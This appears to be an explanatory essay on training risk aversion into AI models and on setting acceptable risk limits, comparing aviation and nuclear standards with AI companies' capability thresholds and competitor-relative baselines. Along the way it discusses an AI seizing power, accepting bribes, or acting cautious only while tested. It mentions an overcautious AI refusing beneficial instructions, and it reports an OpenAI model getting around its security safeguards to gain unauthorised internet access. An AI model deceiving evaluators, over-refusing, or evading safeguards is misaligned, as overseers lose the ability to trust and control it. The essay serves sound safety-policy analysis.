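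Too much caution would also cause problems. An extremely risk-averse AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of accepting a 51% chance of $394. An AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because following it would slightly raise the chance of a disaster. Thornley and MacAskill advise developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

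Outsiders might also try to bribe the AI. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would care more about an offer's credibility than its size, so it would refuse even a universe if it trusted its developer slightly more than the outsider. This defence requires developers to be more trustworthy than anyone else who can reach the AI, which depends on how they behave and not on how the AI is trained.

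### Testing whether a trained attitude holds

Developers can train an AI on small gambles but can't safely give it a real chance to seize power, so the caution it learns from small stakes must carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with imaginary gambles in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. When the stakes were astronomically high, a small model, Qwen3-8B, chose the safe option, cooperation, about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training on low stakes with the best methods.

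This is a large change, but Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues say the method isn't yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe. A model with a 70% chance of cooperating at each of ten independent opportunities would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating every time. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of choosing. It scored the properly cautious reasoning higher in 99.6% of comparisons, so recognising the intended attitude seems easier than acting on it consistently.

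A trained risk attitude should also hold when the form of the decision changes. Dhoot and colleagues hid gambles inside longer tasks, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", made models act through a software tool, and let them divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu. On the two Qwen models, the best character training led to the intended choice in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46% to 57% for direct training on gambles. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. Without a menu, directly trained models often fell back on the answer format they had learned and staked the whole budget.

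None of these changes reworded a gain as a loss, although such rewording affected many of the models in the framing experiments. A fuller test would describe the same final wealth first as a gain and then as a loss, give the odds as past results, change how much the AI already owned, and place the gamble after a run of losses. An AI with the intended attitude should make the same choice each time, as long as its beliefs about the odds stay the same.

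Gambles near the point of indifference are the most informative. With the utility function above, the AI should choose an even chance of $100 or nothing over a sure $37, but choose a sure $39 over that gamble. An AI that always takes the sure amount would pass the second test but fail the first, which would show that it had learned to avoid gambles altogether.

A capable AI with other goals might act cautious only while it thought it was being tested, so even perfect results would leave some doubt. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs real money during training and testing them with much larger prizes than they trained on, for example up to $100,000 after training on prizes below $1,000. Real payments would give a model something to lose, and larger prizes would make it give up more money to keep up an act, though even $100,000 is worth far less than control of the world's resources.

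## Setting an acceptable risk level for AI

An AI model would sometimes cause harm even if it always kept the risk attitude its developer chose, so developers and operators also have to decide how much harm to permit. Engineers and regulators in older industries have set acceptable risk levels for decades, and those levels vary widely between activities.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

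American and European aviation regulators expect any single system failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. According to European guidance, this number is based on past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them.

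The limit is strict, but it doesn't rule out accidents. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours will fly 60 million hours, so a type of failure exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of happening. If all 100 possible types of failure were at the limit, the fleet would have about six catastrophic accidents.

In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set limits on a person's yearly chance of being killed by a plant. The highest tolerable risk was 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, with a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public near new nuclear stations. Anything below 1 in a million was broadly acceptable. Between the upper and lower levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Office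 for Nuclear Regulation has a separate target for disasters, under which the yearly chance that accidents at a site kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

The aircraft limit of one in a billion is for one failure in one hour, while the power station limit of 1 in 10,000 covers everything a plant does in a year, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Someone who flies 50 hours a year in aircraft with all 100 failures at the limit has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying that year from a system failure. That risk is well inside the range that British regulators would tolerate from a power station.

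### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk society finds acceptable from the risks it already tolerated. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, and compared them with the value of the benefits. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from activities imposed on them. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

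Starr's method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, but they may not know about a risk or be able to avoid it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies. They considered many of the existing risks too high, but were willing to allow more risk when the benefits were greater.

People want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and estimated that people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers. About half hoped for a risk roughly 100 times lower than that of current traffic. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found similarly extreme demands in three studies with 4,566 people in 2021. One reason was that most people think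 they drive better than average. A driver who believes she is twice as safe as average has little reason to buy a car that is only 20% safer than average.

### One standard or several

The main argument for a single standard is that a death is equally bad whatever causes it, so society should reduce risk where doing so is cheapest. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham studied 185 life-saving measures in the United States and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year.

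Uneven standards can also delay safer technology. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, while self-driving cars would kill 800 if they replaced human drivers today, or 200 if developers worked on them for another ten years. Waiting would lead to 2,000 more deaths over the decade, if the cars would improve just as quickly on the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled this choice in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of their scenarios, allowing cars that were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

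The argument for several standards is that a death rate leaves out things that matter. A climber chooses the mountain and enjoys the climb, but someone who lives beside a reactor may have had no say in the decision to build it and may benefit little from it. A disaster that kills 1,000 people in one town may also leave nobody to run the hospital or look after the children, unlike 1,000 separate accidents.

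These arguments can be reconciled. A regulator could apply one rule everywhere, weighing the benefit to the people at risk, their consent, the cost of more safety and the size of the worst accident, and the rule would produce different limits for climbing and for reactors. Different limits don't prove inconsistency, just as they don't for a person who takes more risk on a mountain than with savings. They are suspect only when nothing relevant differs. A pedestrian hasn't consented to being hit by a human-driven car or a self-driving one, so consent can't justify a stricter limit for self-driving cars. The chance that one software flaw affects every car at once might justify it, and so might doubt about the manufacturer's safety figures.

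By the same reasoning, the most serious risks from AI should be strictly limited. If someone used a model to help engineer a pandemic, most of the people who died would have had no say in the model's release, so the developer is choosing for strangers, as in the moral proxy problem.

### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

AI companies rarely say what probability of disaster they would accept. They mostly use capability thresholds, which describe a dangerous ability a model might have and the safeguards it would then need. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests and protections against model theft.

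OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two main levels of AI capability. A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could create new ones. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A capability threshold covers only part of what determines the risk. For attacks that people carry out with a model's help, a simple estimate is

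extra attacks per year = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × added chance of success

Suppose 200 people a year try to misuse a model, 1% of them get past its safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success by 5 percentage points. On average, this adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. With 2,000 people trying, it would add one every year. The threshold concerns how much the model helps, and the safeguards affect the share of people who get through. Neither accounts for the number of people who try, so a company could follow its policy in both cases unless the policy also limits the expected number of added attacks.

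AI companies can decide how much risk they would accept before they know how much there is, although the difficulty of measuring it gives them a reason to avoid numbers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the total risk from a model is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on context. AI developers have no record of catastrophes to start from, as aviation regulators had with accidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that in standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risks. Setting them afterwards makes it easy to accept whatever the analysis finds.

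SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' safety policies partly on whether they state a risk tolerance. In 2025 its researchers scored 12 policies against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and almost none of the policies defined a quantitative risk tolerance. The criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so the scores measure how closely a company follows those industries' methods, not how dangerous its models are.

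The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. They must base the tiers on what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The Code sets no acceptable probability of harm, so a company can satisfy it with capability thresholds alone.

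Companies also describe risks in words. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment (harmful tendencies that training has left in a model) as "low", and severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment as "very unlikely". Readers can interpret such phrases very differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, while an aviation engineer would expect a far smaller figure.

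### The choice of baseline

A company can estimate marginal risk, the risk that its model adds compared with some baseline, instead of total risk. Williams and colleagues describe four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but object to some uses of a competitor's model as the baseline.

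The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack would be 3.3% after a new model's release. The table gives invented figures for the chance in other circumstances.

| Baseline | Yearly chance at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models at all | 1.0% | 2.3 points |
| Only the models of 2023 | 1.5% | 1.8 points |
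| The company's previous model | 3.0% | 0.3 points |
| A competitor's current model | 3.2% | 0.1 points |

The world after the release is the same in every row. A board that would reject an added risk of 2.3 points but approve one of 0.1 points could therefore reach either decision, depending on which row its staff present. The saver with two brochures has a similar problem. The rows are answers to different questions, and the last is the right one for a board that wants to know what its own release would change. But the board can't tell from it whether 3.3% is acceptable.

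According to Williams and colleagues, 13 organisations had published safety policies by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. Some of these references were vague. Microsoft, for example, planned to compare its models with available tools, including models that anyone can download.

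Meta's version would count a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would meet that condition, because an attacker could use the other one.

### How competitors entered the policies

Williams and colleagues trace most of these changes, and the table adds Anthropic's 2026 policy.

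| Date | Company | What the policy allowed because of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Nothing |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Nothing |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
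| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Making its adoption of the protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjusting its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adjusting security levels if similar public models had weaker security, with the broader February clause removed |
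| February 2026 | Anthropic | Treating its strictest standards as recommendations for the industry, which it would not promise to follow alone |

OpenAI's clause says it would lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's policy changed the most. In 2023, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced this with two sets of standards, one that Anthropic expects to meet whatever others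 do and a more ambitious one for the whole industry.

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out when competitors' behaviour would bind Anthropic. The commitments concern "highly capable" models, which can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
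| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

This leaves out what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case, although it would "strongly consider" a pause. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. It must also acknowledge when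 its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

Anthropic revised its threshold for "highly capable" models in April and July 2026. Under the July version, AI progress counts as dramatically faster if one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought without AI's help. So if compute and better algorithms would normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, the threshold is 81 times (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the speed-up. Anthropic said it would not count a case in which AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then continue at a steady rate.

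In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 of the policy as current.

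In August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September it designated Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for its release. Crossing a capability threshold thus changes the conditions for releasing a model but doesn't necessarily prevent its release.

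### The argument from total industry risk

Anthropic justified the 2026 change by arguing that society should care about the combined risk from all AI developers. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

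The argument is strongest for misuse of models that anyone can download. If a free model already gives full instructions for a weapon, blocking the same instructions in a paid one protects few people. The argument is weaker when a company has to judge models it doesn't control. Williams and colleagues say the company would have to show that the other model is as capable as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that copying those safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Public test results may exaggerate what a competitor's model can do, and companies keep some safeguards secret. In 2025, Anthropic was not even sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

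The number of users matters too. Suppose a small company's chatbot has 10 million users and gives advice that seriously harms 1 in a million of them each year, or 10 people. A larger company has 500 million users and better safeguards, so its chatbot harms 1 in 5 million, or 100 people. If the larger company weakens its safeguards to match its competitor's, its chatbot will harm 500 people a year, including 400 it could have avoided harming. Risks can also grow when people combine models, since one may supply a skill that another lacks.

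Matching competitors can also weaken safety across the industry. One careless company might prompt several others to lower their safeguards at once, or standards might slip in small steps that nobody notices. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer should prevent this, but only if OpenAI measures that developer's risk correctly. Suppose two companies take turns adjusting their safeguards, and each aims for 5% less risk than the other but overestimates the other's risk by 20%. Each adjustment then leaves a company with 14% more risk than its competitor (0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14). After ten adjustments, the risk is about 3.7 times its starting level.

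Other industries seldom let firms use a worse competitor as the baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does use a comparative rule, known by its French initials, GAMAB, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. The baseline therefore rises when someone builds a safer system.

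### Strategy or a change in risk attitude

A company that lowers its safeguards because a competitor has may be pursuing the same aim in new circumstances, like the bird that switches to the unpredictable patch because it is short of food. The change may look like a greater willingness to take risks.

Suppose a company wants only to minimise the chance of a catastrophe from any developer's AI, and its own model adds 1 percentage point to that chance. If the company pauses, it removes that point but loses influence over other developers, and the risk from their AI rises.

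| Other developers | Total risk if the company continues | Total risk if it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% + 1% = 2% | 0% + 1.2% = 1.2% |
| Careless | 1% + 6% = 7% | 0% + 8.5% = 8.5% |

The company should pause if the others are careful and continue if they are careless. Its aim and the risk from its own model are the same in both rows, so the different choices are not evidence that its risk attitude changed.

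This reasoning can still lead to a bad result when everyone follows it. If five developers each add 1 percentage point of risk, and each correctly believes that pausing alone would raise the others' total by 1.5 points, all five will continue and the total risk will be 5%. It would be zero if they all paused. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem and argues that independent third parties should judge all the leading developers.

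The conclusion also depends heavily on the company's estimate of its own influence. If pausing would raise the careless developers' risk only from 6% to 6.5%, the company should pause too. The company makes this estimate itself, while earning money from the models it keeps building. It may also be trying to meet a target, and managers who fall behind a target often take more risk. An outsider who sees only the decision can't tell whether the company is sincerely trying to reduce risk or serving its own interests.

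A better test is whether the company also tightens its safeguards when competitors tighten theirs, as a company with a consistent strategy should. Anthropic partly commits to this in its appendix. If a company cites competitors only when it wants to loosen its rules, strategy is a less convincing explanation.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. Anthropic will also wait two weeks after it trains a new frontier-advancing model before using it in research to improve later ones. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models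 in September, after one got around its security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

Both companies accepted a competitive disadvantage, so they don't treat every delay as self-defeating. But the delays also fit the strategic argument, since a leading company may lose little influence by waiting a few weeks. Anthropic's chief executive makes a version of that argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a leading company can pull others towards safer practices and that stopping altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He now also thinks the whole industry should slow down, and he wants Congress to require it.

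Amodei argues that developers' choices change the odds of an AI disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of a bad outcome. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This is a good reason to work on safeguards, but developers also need a limit on the risk they will accept. A developer that can reduce a risk from 5% to 1%, and then to 0.1% with more effort, still has to decide when the risk is low enough to go ahead.

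### What a limit has to specify

Suppose a company allows each new release to carry up to 10% more risk than the one before. Ten releases that use the whole allowance multiply the original risk by

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

Suppose a company allows each AI model to be 10% riskier than the one before it. If the first model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the tenth release after it could have a chance of about 1 in 3,900. After 25 releases, the risk could be almost 11 times the original. Judging each release alone is a form of narrow bracketing, and no single decision looks reckless. If the company instead limited every release to 10% above the first model, the risk could never exceed about 1 in 9,100. Both rules allow a 10% increase, so a percentage limit means little unless the company specifies the baseline and whether it changes with each release.

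A limit on each action can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an operator permits an AI agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful mistake each time it acts, and the agent takes 10,000 independent actions. The chance of at least one harmful mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If 1,000 customers each have the agent take ten actions a day, it takes 10,000 actions a day in total. To keep the daily chance of a harmful mistake at 1%, the operator would need a limit of about 1 in a million per action. A risk limit therefore has to specify how many actions it covers, or apply to everything the agent does in a stated period.

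The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has a flaw that makes 1% of its actions harmful, and that otherwise it never causes harm. The average rate of harm is still 1 in 10,000 actions, but over 10,000 actions there is a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of about 100 harmful mistakes. An operator who could cope with one mistake but not with 100 should prefer independent errors, even though they make at least one harmful mistake far more likely. Both cases meet the same limit on the average, so the operator also needs a limit on the size of the worst outcome.

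An acceptable risk level needs a definition of the harm, because mistakes can range from deleting a file to deleting a hospital database. The next table compares established limits with the tiers that AI companies use or are expected to define under the EU Code.

| Limit or tier | Harm | Baseline | Period | Number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | A catastrophic failure | None, since it limits total risk | One flight hour | Grows with hours flown |
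| British industrial plants | Death of a member of the public | None, since it limits total risk | One year | Everything the plant does |
| OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical risks | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Tools available in 2021 | None | None |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | An event at least as bad as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | None | None |
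| EU Code tiers | Defined by each company for each risk | Left to the company | None required | None required |

The AI tiers specify harm and baseline fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic both compare a model with the tools of a fixed year, so the baseline doesn't gradually drift as it would if they compared each model with the latest release. But the tiers don't give a probability, and a period or number of uses would be meaningless without one. Two companies could have models on the same tier, one with a million users and the other with 500 million, and the tier would not show which posed more risk.

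Tiers are still useful for deciding when to add safeguards, because a company can test a model's abilities more easily than it can estimate the chance of a pandemic. They would work better if they were based on a limit on total risk. For example, a developer might decide that all uses of its models combined, including stolen copies, may add no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills 100 or more people, compared with a world without its models. It could then divide this allowance among biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, as aviation regulators divided theirs among 100 possible failures, and work out what safeguards each tier would need to keep each risk within its share.

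An operator can collect direct evidence about how often an AI agent causes minor harm. If the agent takes 10,000 independent actions without a harmful mistake, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take about three million actions without harm. The acceptable risk of a catastrophe is too small to confirm by waiting for disasters, so the developer has to estimate the probability of each step that could lead to one, and those estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A stated limit would at least let outsiders see how far off the estimates could be before the risk exceeded it.

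Limiting each developer's risk also doesn't limit the industry's total risk. If ten developers each used an allowance of 1 in 100,000 a year, the total would be about 1 in 10,000, and every new developer would add to it. Someone with authority over all the developers would have to set a total limit and divide it among them. A developer that found a competitor exceeding its share would then have reason to complain to the regulator, but not to raise its own risk.
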